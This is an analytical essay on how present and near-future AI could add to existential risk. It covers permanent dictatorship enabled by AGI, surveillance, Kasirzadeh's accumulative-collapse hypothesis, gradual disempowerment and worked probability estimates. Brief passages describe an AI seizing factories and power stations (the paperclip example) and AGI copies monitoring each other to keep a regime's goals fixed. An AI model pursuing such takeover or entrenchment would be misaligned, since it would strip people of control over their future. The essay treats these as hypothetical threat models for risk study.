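Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make lock-in possible on a scale that no earlier technology has allowed. They define lock-in by predictability, so something is locked in once a wide range of possible long-term outcomes has shrunk to a narrow one. Ord defines lock-in as key features of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change, which leaves it unclear who has to be unable to change them. Under the newer definition, a regime is locked in even if its ruler could abolish it, as long as he is certain never to do so.

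Their argument has three steps. First, AGI could preserve a ruler's goals. Computer files can already be copied without errors, and an institution could keep copies all over the world. But a written constitution can't answer questions its authors never thought of. An AGI that had learned the ruler's views in detail could judge new cases as he would have, centuries after his death.

Second, AGI could carry out those goals without human help, replacing the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal to cooperate has ended past regimes. Each AGI's goals might slowly change as it learned about the world, so the institution would need ways to prevent this. It could restart a system from an old copy, ask several copies to vote, or have less experienced copies supervise the others. If the institution still feared change, it could ban new technology and philosophy altogether.

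Third, an institution that already dominated the world could prevent its overthrow by assigning an AGI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour by one rough estimate. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world now produces. They expect the price to fall greatly, and they doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

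They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years. They are less sure of the second step than of the others, because nobody yet knows how to make AGI reliably pursue its makers' intended goals. They are describing what would be possible, not predicting that anyone will do it.

| What permanent rule needs | AI in December 2026 | What AGI would supply |
|---|---|---|
| An exact record of the ruler's goals | Already possible | Little more |
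| Sound judgement about new situations | Often good, but can change from one attempt to the next | A deputy at least as capable as a person |
| Workers and soldiers who can't refuse | Does much office work; people still do most physical work | Replacements for everyone the regime depends on, given enough robots |
| Loyalty that doesn't fade | Developers can't guarantee it | Possible only if they learn how to |
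| No rival able to intervene | Several companies and countries have strong models | Nothing by itself; the argument assumes that the institution already dominates |

The third row matters most because AI that preserves a dead ruler's wishes cannot enforce them without a workforce of its own. If Stalin had left a perfect copy of his mind on a computer, it could have told the Politburo in 1953 that Khrushchev was betraying him, but it could not have arrested Khrushchev. Its orders would have had force only as long as the army chose to obey them.

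#### Two ways round the need for AGI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AI that is "substantially subhuman in some areas" might be enough. A regime wouldn't need machines that could write novels, for example, if it had machines that could fight, repair power lines and detect disloyalty. So a permanent dictatorship before AGI isn't impossible, but it would still need reliable robots in huge numbers and would still have to deal with the rest of the world.

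Alternatively, a dictatorship could use present AI to survive until better AI arrives. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that an institution needn't be permanent from the start. It could secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for centuries. In the earlier example, halving the yearly risk of collapse from 2% to 1% barely changed the chance of lasting 1,000 years, but it would raise the chance of lasting another 20 years from 67% to 82%. If AGI arrived within those 20 years, more dictatorships would still be in power to use it.

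This is probably the most important way existing AI contributes to permanent dictatorship. It applies only if someone eventually builds AGI or if another technology takes its place, such as a cure for ageing combined with reliable screening of officials.

### Could surveillance prevent a catastrophe?

Surveillance might also reduce existential risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, today's world would have about 800 such people.

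Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half its economic output for more than a decade, a threshold well short of extinction. The possible remedies he discusses include very effective policing to stop individuals and much stronger global governance to stop states. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He recognises that such a system could lead to tyranny and doesn't claim that the world should build it now.

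AI makes both sides of this argument more urgent. It may help more people make a pathogen, and it greatly lowers the cost of monitoring everyone who might try.

One reply to Bostrom's argument is that governments can often control dangerous materials without watching everybody. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which few places can produce. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has ordered part of a deadly virus, and AI developers can refuse to help design one. These controls work only when a weapon requires something scarce, so the argument is strongest for weapons that don't.

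A government that watches its citizens may be more dangerous than the citizens it watches. The Soviet Union was one of the most intrusive police states in history. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Watching Soviet citizens more closely wouldn't have stopped a programme that their own government ran.

Repressive states also tend to notice disasters late because people are afraid to report bad news. Caplan's example is Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade in 1941. Caplan grants that such states can respond with great force once they take a danger seriously. But he warns that fear of some other, perhaps exaggerated, catastrophe could persuade people to accept the world government he fears most. *Stable totalitarianism* raises the same concern about international cooperation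 and monitoring.

Because a pathogen made in one unwatched country could spread to all the others, surveillance that protected everyone would have to cover the whole world. If that required a world government, Caplan's estimates would put the risk of a thousand-year tyranny at 25%, compared with 0.1% without one. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. If it stayed that high for ten centuries, the total risk would be about 29%. On these figures, a world government that prevented every such pandemic would add almost as much risk as it removed, and one that prevented only half of them would add more than it removed. Both estimates are guesses, and the comparison treats the two outcomes as equally bad, though Caplan wonders whether endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

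The choice is less stark if countries can cooperate on surveillance without merging. Forethought argues that the chance of an AGI project becoming a world government is one reason, though not a decisive one, to put several democracies in charge of it under a temporary agreement. A monitoring agency could be set up the same way. What it monitors also matters, because inspecting laboratories that handle dangerous viruses reveals almost nothing that would help a government find its critics, while recording every conversation would give the government nearly all the information it needed.

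## Could separate harms add up to an irreversible collapse?

Propaganda, cyberattacks, surveillance and concentrated power each seem unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe alone before AGI. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that they could do so together. In her accumulative hypothesis, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society over the years, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

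She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a single abrupt event ends or ruins humanity's future. The usual example is an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories, power stations and eventually everything else, and each gain makes the next one easier. The disturbance starts in one machine and spreads to nearly every part of society without effective resistance.

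In an accumulative catastrophe, ordinary AI systems that different people run for different purposes cause many separate disturbances. Each disturbance directly affects only part of society, such as the banks or the news media, but the damage spreads because those parts depend on one another. Society also gradually gets worse at repairing the damage. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem trivial add up to a significant total.

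### How a power grid collapses

Kasirzadeh's argument relies on three ideas from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another: the feedback loop, the cascade and the critical threshold. The technical failure that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved all three.

Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits. Many power stations help to hold it down, but they disconnect automatically when it rises too high, to protect their equipment. At 12:32:57 some generators near Granada disconnected. With less equipment holding the voltage down, it rose, so more generators disconnected, which raised it further in a feedback loop, where an effect strengthens its own cause. The failures spread from Granada to Badajoz, Seville and other provinces in a cascade, each helping to set off the next. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the disconnections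 became self-reinforcing once the main network passed 435 kilovolts. That was roughly the critical threshold, beyond which a modest disturbance could bring down the whole system. By 12:33:29 all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power.

According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, engineers had taken sensible steps to calm unusual oscillations on the network earlier that day. The steps worked but also raised the voltage, which made the later problem worse. The automatic safeguards, which cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, could not stop a failure caused by high voltage.

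But the cascade stopped at the border. The lines to France disconnected and, apart from a small area of southern France, people in the rest of Europe noticed no disturbance. Engineers restored power within a day. A much larger cascade would have to get past many such disconnections and then overwhelm efforts to repair the damage.

### The scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves. Automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed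 before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the global economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Officials struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have left people distrustful of one another and their governments. AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail as conditions change. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response.

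| Step | What AI had done by December 2026 | What the scenario adds |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Changed opinions in experiments; helped propagandists write | Public debate that barely functions |
| Insecurity | Broken into company networks; found software flaws | Repeated attacks on national grids; pathogens made by near-novices |
| Surveillance and loss of rights | Helped Chinese police reduce local unrest; screened foreign students' posts in the US | Monitoring and self-censorship almost everywhere |
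| Economic disruption | Taken over some office and programming tasks | Nearly 40% of older jobs gone, with few new ones |
| Grid attacks on three continents | Attacked simulated industrial controls that nobody was defending | Simultaneous attacks with lasting effects |
| Crashes, riots and wars | Not a question of AI's ability | Each crisis worsens the others faster than people can respond |
| No recovery | Not a question of AI's ability | Nobody ever rebuilds |

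The first three rows extend things that AI already does. The economic row goes further, since Kasirzadeh imagines AI that maintains and improves itself so well that the promised new jobs never appear. That is close to AGI, but her hypothesis could hold without it, because a society can become fragile with much less unemployment than she imagines. The last row is the weakest because Kasirzadeh explains how a blackout might lead to war, but not why the survivors would fail to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery only has to restore enough capacity for a worthwhile human future, not today's institutions or technology. This makes it harder to show that a collapse would be permanent.

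### Harms that have already combined

Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues point out in *Global systemic risk* that researchers usually study AI, climate change, nuclear war and other dangers separately, although each can make the others worse. A few real cases show that information attacks, computer intrusions and surveillance can reinforce one another.

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Trading programs and frightened investors sold shares, and the main American share index briefly lost about $136 billion. It recovered within minutes, once the agency corrected the story. In May 2017 hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of its state news agency. Within two weeks Saudi Arabia and three other countries cut off relations with Qatar and began a blockade that lasted until 2021. They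 had older grievances, so the hack may only have given them a pretext.

In March 2022, hackers broke into a Ukrainian television channel and posted an AI-generated deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, Zelensky answered it almost at once, and it had no visible effect on the fighting.

Surveillance can also supply material for propaganda. Kasirzadeh cites Poland, where Pegasus, spyware sold to governments, repeatedly infected Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the opposition's 2019 election campaign. State television then broadcast doctored versions of his messages. AI would make it easier to turn surveillance into propaganda, because a language model could search thousands of stolen messages for useful material in minutes. But the governing party lost power after the 2023 election, and parliament opened an inquiry into the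 spyware.

It is harder to show that surveillance companies gain political influence from their work. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave about $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance became vice-president in 2025. But Thiel was also an early investor in Facebook, and the donation doesn't show that surveillance contracts paid for influence or that influence brought contracts.

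These cases support the claim that harms interact, but each case combined only two or three harms. In most of the cases somebody corrected the lie or removed the culprits.

### Repair

Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose that AI adds an amount of damage *h* to a society each year, and that people repair a fraction *r* of the existing damage, *D*. Then:

*D* next year = (1 − *r*) × *D* + *h*

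If harms add *h* units of damage each year and people repair a fraction *r* of the total, the damage levels off at *h*/*r*. With *h* at 5 and a quarter of the damage repaired each year, it never exceeds 20. If people repair only a tenth, it climbs towards 50. A society that would collapse at 40 therefore survives the first case but not the second, even though the harms are the same. These numbers are invented, but they show that a steady stream of harms is not enough. The harms have to keep growing or weaken people's ability to repair the damage.

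Kasirzadeh assumes that this ability declines, and there are plausible reasons it might. People who distrust their government cooperate less in an emergency, officials under a repressive regime hide bad news, and rich companies can block laws that would restrain them.

Jedlička thinks that both Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* treat people as passive. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers broke new machines that threatened their livelihoods, and in 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI. The same harm is also unlikely to weaken all countries at the same speed, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

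The complaint is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram does include partial recoveries on the way to collapse. Resistance also doesn't always make a society safer. Jedlička expects that people who depend on AI for their income could come into conflict with people it has displaced, and that fear of more advanced AI could disrupt society before anyone builds it.

### Would people recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's future. She replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected than ours, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now become a global one.

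The pandemic showed that harm can spread everywhere, but not that it can become permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the next year. The connections that carried the virus also let scientists share its genetic sequence within weeks and companies ship billions of doses of vaccine. Kasirzadeh would need evidence about recovery to defend her last step.

#### Past collapses

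The longest record comes from archaeology. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years, since more dated remains from a period suggest that more people lived then. The study found 154 population downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Activity fell by more than half in about a third of them. In 40%, it had regained at least 90% of its earlier level by the end of the downturn, and new downturns often interrupted the rest.

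Populations that suffered downturns more often were better at withstanding and recovering from them. Riris and colleagues think people learned to adapt through repeated shocks. The causation could also run partly the other way, because a population that recovers quickly can suffer another downturn sooner. If Riris and colleagues are right, modern societies may struggle to recover from a collapse, because they have had little practice.

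Larger political collapses took longer to repair. *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* recounts that after the Roman Empire fell, several successors tried to rebuild what western Europe had lost, but collapsed before they reached Rome's level. Western Europe did eventually recover, but it took centuries.

#### A modern global collapse

After a worldwide collapse, survivors might have no thriving neighbour to help them. *From Regions to the World* argues that a general crisis is less likely now than in the past, but that the world would probably not recover from a full systemic collapse.

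Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that rebuilding from almost nothing would take roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Moving from hunting and gathering to settled farming would take about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial state about 2,500 more, and reaching modern industry about another 500. Jehn calls this an educated guess, and it assumes a stable climate suitable for farming.

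Survivors of a blackout and a war would probably start much further along. Jehn is less confident about the last stage, because an industrial revolution has started independently only once and people have already burned much of the easily reached coal. But ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal. Even a 5,000-year recovery would be short compared with the million years or so that a typical mammal species lasts. The disaster would still be appalling, but humanity's long-term potential could survive it.

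Recovery also requires enough people. The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on essays by economists who argue that population doesn't automatically recover. If 1% of today's population survived and grew by 0.5% a year, it would take about 920 years to return to eight billion. If births only matched deaths, the population would never return to that level. But today's low birth rates occur mostly in societies with cities, schools and contraception, which a collapse might destroy.

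People can improve their chances of recovering from a collapse before it happens. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models collapse and recovery using the share of knowledge and resources that survives and the delay before rebuilding begins. Seed banks and stores of essential knowledge raise the share that survives. The seed vault in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, already holds over a million samples.

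None of this rules out a permanent collapse, and the evidence from small farming societies may be a poor guide to a world of eight billion people. But it shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who says a collapse would be irreversible.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people can vote, strike or shop elsewhere, and partly because these institutions need people. In America, workers earn about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A café sells people coffee because they have money, which they get mainly by doing work that somebody needs.

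AI could remove that need. If it did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, a company that kept human managers would lose to one that didn't. As wages disappeared, businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and, like rulers with robot armies, would no longer depend on their citizens' cooperation. Harmful ideologies could also last longer. Until now, an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

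Protecting people in one area might weaken them in another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income to replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to oil states. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can evidently outlast the need that helped create them, at least for several decades.

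The milder outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in a booming economy that AI runs. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could be an existential catastrophe if permanent, and absolute disempowerment could end in extinction.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions that have stopped working, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may work extremely well but no longer serve people. The two outcomes also tend to exclude each other. AI can't run an economy without power stations and chip factories, so a collapse like the one Kasirzadeh imagines would make human labour necessary again.

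The two routes differ just as much in the AI they require. The accumulative route could begin with existing systems, because it needs only enough harm to make society fragile. Gradual disempowerment needs something close to AGI, even if AI gets there slowly. Before then, existing AI could make some workers less necessary, but employers and governments would still need most of the others.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

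Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She argues that its complexity makes it more realistic than the paperclip story, and calls for computer simulations and for monitoring in each part of society.

Even if Kasirzadeh's model is realistic, it may be impossible to test because she doesn't say how much damage a society can take before it collapses. Without a threshold, almost any series of harms could count as a step towards collapse. She leaves the choice of thresholds to later work, but researchers could already test her assumption that societies are getting worse at repairing damage.

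#### What social media shows

Social media is the nearest precedent for small effects that add up. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that a feed can show someone an ever narrower range of views even when every post in it is acceptable. They cite research in which people who were given approval online for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. Average effects could also hide serious harm to a minority. In one study of adolescents, social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no change for the rest.

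Li and colleagues think chatbots could strengthen such loops because they write a new reply for each user and may remember earlier conversations. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a lonely user might encourage him to reveal more, which someone could then use to manipulate him. They say research has not established this whole loop. One experiment found that three weeks with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world company. In another, four-week experiment, the type of chatbot people received made no significant difference. The heaviest users did worse, but they had chosen how much to use their chatbots, so their problems may have come first.

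These effects are on individuals, and even a great many lonely or misinformed people would fall far short of an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The research is more useful for showing how to detect accumulating harm, which requires following the same people or institutions over time instead of checking one answer or one incident.

#### Early warning signs

The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses Report* (2025) says that people usually can't predict when or where a trigger will occur, but researchers can track the slow stresses that make it dangerous. Warning signs can still be hard to interpret. The Spanish grid's voltage began to swing noticeably at 10:30, two hours before the blackout, yet its operators still calculated that the grid could survive the loss of any single component.

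Slower recovery from small shocks may be the most useful warning sign. Many natural systems take longer to settle after a disturbance as they approach a threshold, and the equation for repair implies something similar for societies. Researchers could record how many days hospitals take to recover from each cyberattack, how long the correction to a false rumour takes to reach most people, and how quickly courts stop an illegal surveillance programme. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would become more plausible if those times grew in many countries as AI spread, and less plausible if they shrank.

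Gradual disempowerment would have different signs. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking workers' share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. Each measure needs careful interpretation. For example, American workers' share of income fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before modern chatbots, and economists still disagree about why.

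Li and colleagues suggest watching chatbots for repeated agreement without good reason, advice that steadily narrows, and personal details that reappear in unrelated conversations. Detecting these patterns would require keeping and reading months of people's private conversations, which could add to surveillance. They therefore recommend asking for consent, collecting as little data as possible and deleting it early.

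## How much do these effects add to existential risk?

Ord's measure of how much a risk factor adds to existential risk uses two probabilities, and nobody knows either of them well. Working through the calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter most.

### Ord's measure

Let *X* be an existential catastrophe within the next century, and *f* the level of a risk factor, such as AI-assisted cyberattack. In *The Precipice*, Ord measures the factor's contribution as the difference between two probabilities:

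Pr(*X* | *f* at its present level) − Pr(*X* | *f* at its lowest achievable level)

The vertical bar means "given". Ord puts total existential risk at 1 in 6 and guesses that a tenth of it comes from great-power war, which is about 1 in 60. Some of that comes from the danger that rival states would develop AGI carelessly, so the figure for a world without AGI would be lower.

Most AI risk factors can't be reduced to zero. For example, propagandists will keep the open-weight models they already have, whatever governments do. The measure therefore includes only the risk that people could still remove, which is less than the difference in risk between our world and one without AI.

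### A worked example

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, according to the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, which reproduces his table. 80,000 Hours reports that his figure is 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. These are chances of permanent ruin, and the chance of a nuclear war that humanity survives is much higher.

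Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI raises the nuclear risk by 20% and the risk from engineered pandemics by 5%:

- Nuclear war: 20% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 5,000.
- Engineered pandemics: 5% of 1 in 30 is 1 in 600.

The percentage increase in risk from AI is only a quarter as large for pandemics as for nuclear war, but it adds more than eight times as much existential risk. AI would have to more than double the risk from nuclear war to add the same 1 in 600. The size of the original risk can therefore matter more than the percentage by which AI increases it.

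| Hazard | Ord's estimate for a century | Added by a 10% relative rise |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 300 |
| "Other" human-made risks, including permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The "other" row also covers nanotechnology and a few stranger dangers, and we don't know how much of it Ord assigned to dystopia.

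These figures suggest a different ranking from the one in the 2022 diagram, where Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen gave weight to how many hazards an effect of AI influences. An effect that increased only the risk from engineered pandemics could add more existential risk than one that increased the risks from nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together. If propaganda led people to distrust vaccines, and this made humanity 1% more likely to succumb to each kind of pandemic, it would add 1 in 3,000 to existential risk through engineered pandemics but only 1 in a million through natural ones.

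Ord's estimates may already include some of AI's influence, since he was describing the world he expected. If his 1 in 1,000 includes a 20% rise due to AI, AI accounts for a sixth of it, or 1 in 6,000. The estimates are also old. Ord later concluded that nuclear risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. He also concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions look likely to stay well below the worst projections and scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect.

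### Chains and alternative routes

The 20% and the 5% are invented. To replace them with estimates, researchers would have to examine each step by which AI might do harm, and long chains of steps produce small numbers. Take a nuclear war that starts with an AI-assisted intrusion, and suppose the chances over a century are as follows:

1. An intruder gets into a nuclear warning or command system: 50%.
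2. The country attacked mistakes this for the start of a first strike: 10%.
3. It responds with nuclear weapons: 10%.
4. The exchange becomes an all-out war: 20%.
5. The war permanently destroys humanity's potential: 2%.

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them together gives an overall estimate of 1 in 50,000. This estimate is sensitive to modest errors in the same direction. If every figure were twice as high, it would be about 1 in 1,600, and if every figure were half as high, it would be about 1 in 1.6 million, a thousandfold difference.

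Multiplying the probabilities along one chain of events also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. An error in an AI-written intelligence report could start the war, as could fear that submarines had become detectable. Ten independent routes, each with a chance of 1 in 50,000, would together have a chance of about 1 in 5,000. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that we can infer little about overall risk from blocking one route until someone has examined the other routes and the weaknesses they share.

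The way researchers set up the problem can largely determine the answer. People who are unsure often say 50%. If someone gives 50% to each of six steps that must all happen, the chance of catastrophe is under 2%, but if the six are independent routes, any of which would be enough, it is over 98%. Erik Jenner raised this problem in response to an analysis of AGI that multiplied people's survey answers. He notes that some respondents may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened before they judge the next one, and that a few answers that are too low can greatly lower the final estimate.

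Failures at different steps can also be correlated, so that one makes the others more likely. Suppose we think societies are either sturdy, with a 10% chance of failing at each of three steps, or fragile, with a 90% chance, and we consider the two equally likely. The average chance of failure at each step is 50%, and multiplying that across three steps gives 12.5%. But a fragile society would fail at all three steps 73% of the time and a sturdy one 0.1% of the time, so the correct answer is the average of those, about 36%. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends on this kind of correlation.

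### What have people published?

There appears to be no published estimate of how much AI short of AGI adds to existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen left it to future work to estimate how likely their routes are relative to one another, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability either.

The best-known figures don't measure how much these effects add to existential risk. Ord gave 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence", by which he mainly meant a powerful system that seizes control. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he never made clear whether the figure also covers misuse, or structural effects such as AI destabilising nuclear strategy. Forethought's 23% assumes superintelligence, and Caplan's 5% for lasting world totalitarianism predates modern AI.

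Surveys of AI researchers have the same gap. The often-quoted median estimate of a 5% risk concerns AI that reaches human level. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. But something can deserve extreme concern without threatening humanity's future, and the survey did not ask how likely either was to do so.

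The closest estimate is from 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI had that capability but models had stronger safeguards and screening of DNA orders was compulsory, the median was 0.4%.

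It would be wrong to apply that fivefold increase to Ord's 1 in 30. Doing so would imply that engineered pandemics are about as dangerous as everything on his list combined. COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people without threatening civilisation. A chatbot might enable a novice to cause a large outbreak long before anyone could make a pathogen that ended humanity's prospects. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on smaller events are mostly an unreliable guide to extreme ones.

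### Does AI reduce risk overall?

None of the additions in the worked example account for AI's benefits. If AI also made humanity 6% less likely to succumb to an engineered pandemic, the reduction in risk would be 1 in 500, which would more than cancel both additions. The evidence doesn't rule out a benefit of that size, but it doesn't show that one exists either.

Some of AI's most promising uses are in biology. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of about 200 million. Ord adds that this doesn't directly affect existential risk, and that faster progress in biology may also create new dangers before anyone has prepared for them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect AI to help with clean power and climate research.

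Some defences against pandemics would also make propaganda less dangerous. Ord is enthusiastic about cleaning indoor air with filters and germicidal light, and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, which could reveal a new pathogen before anybody has symptoms. These measures need little cooperation from the public, so they could protect people who don't trust the health ministry. AI might help to spot an unfamiliar sequence in the data, but somebody still has to buy the sequencers and filters, and Ord found British and American spending on future pandemics disappointing even after COVID-19.

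So we don't know whether the net effect is to raise or lower existential risk. This is a serious gap for decisions about AI as a whole, such as whether to halt its development, but it matters much less for narrower decisions. Car makers fit seat belts without knowing whether cars save more lives, by carrying patients to hospital, than crashes take. Similarly, a government can restrict facial recognition at protests and still pay for AI that designs vaccines.

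### Stretching the word "existential"

Some critics think that calling propaganda or surveillance an existential risk stretches the term until it means little. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using "existential risk" mainly for human extinction, because most of the debate about AI is about that. Their definition would exclude permanent dictatorship and any collapse that left survivors, and nuclear war with present arsenals would add almost nothing to the risk.

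Engineered pathogens would remain. Swoboda and colleagues count misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as one of the two main routes to extinction, and it doesn't require AGI. They cite an experiment published in 2022, in which researchers took a program meant to find medicines and used it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some perhaps deadlier than any known. (The researchers did not make any of them.)

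In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord illustrates the wider definition with "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. He says this may still sound technologically impossible, but "not much would need to change" from some present trends. That seems too strong a claim about surveillance before AGI, because a regime would need much more than cameras.

If an existential catastrophe is a loss of value or potential, somebody has to decide which futures are valuable. *Democratising Risk* argues that the field has relied on one group's utilitarian and longtermist assumptions to decide this, and proposes studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what would be lost. This objection is strongest for comfortable dystopias, where people may reasonably disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, but it gives little reason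 not to count a regime that enslaves everyone as an existential catastrophe.

Definitions of existential catastrophe based on expected value, which Greaves discusses alongside others, would blur the distinction between a catastrophe and a risk factor. Suppose a fifty-year dictatorship halved humanity's chance of a good future and then fell. If humanity recovered, we would look back on the dictatorship as a terrible episode. But when it began, it would have destroyed half the expected value of humanity's future, which might be enough to call it existential. For most practical purposes, it is clearer to keep the narrower definition and state how much the dictatorship raises the risk.

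### Are the numbers worth having?

Ord warns that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin is enough to reverse the ranking in the worked example. If the nuclear estimate is three times too low and the pandemic estimate three times too high, nuclear war adds about 1 in 1,700 and engineered pandemics about 1 in 1,800. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls even a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject.

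The largest estimates may also be too high. When someone ranks many hazards using uncertain guesses, a hazard can reach the top because it is dangerous or because the guess was too high. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Engineered pandemics dominate the table above, so overestimating their risk would distort the total most.

*A critique of The Precipice* notes that Ord's figures rest on judgement, that experts often forecast badly, and that forecasters get almost no feedback on existential risks. It finds no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further on AI, arguing that governments should not use such forecasts in their decisions.

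A government that ignores the numbers still has to decide what to fund, though, and calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate. Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. If one person thinks AI adds a risk of 1 in 600 and another thinks it adds 1 in 60,000, they can compare their estimates for each link in the chain and may find that they differ only about whether survivors would rebuild. Nobody has the evidence to produce a single figure for AI's contribution, and such a figure would hide where the estimates differ.

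Some measures are worth taking even without precise estimates of the risks. *A critique of The Precipice* suggests investing in resilience, such as food and medicine for survivors and the knowledge needed to rebuild. These would help after a war, a pandemic or a disaster no one predicted, so their value depends less on ranking the causes correctly.

### Distraction from present harm

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues make a similar argument, on the grounds that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They compare worry about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial that the worse a disaster would be, the less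 likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This principle applies to finite losses too, but using it requires some idea of the probability, which we lack for pre-AGI routes.

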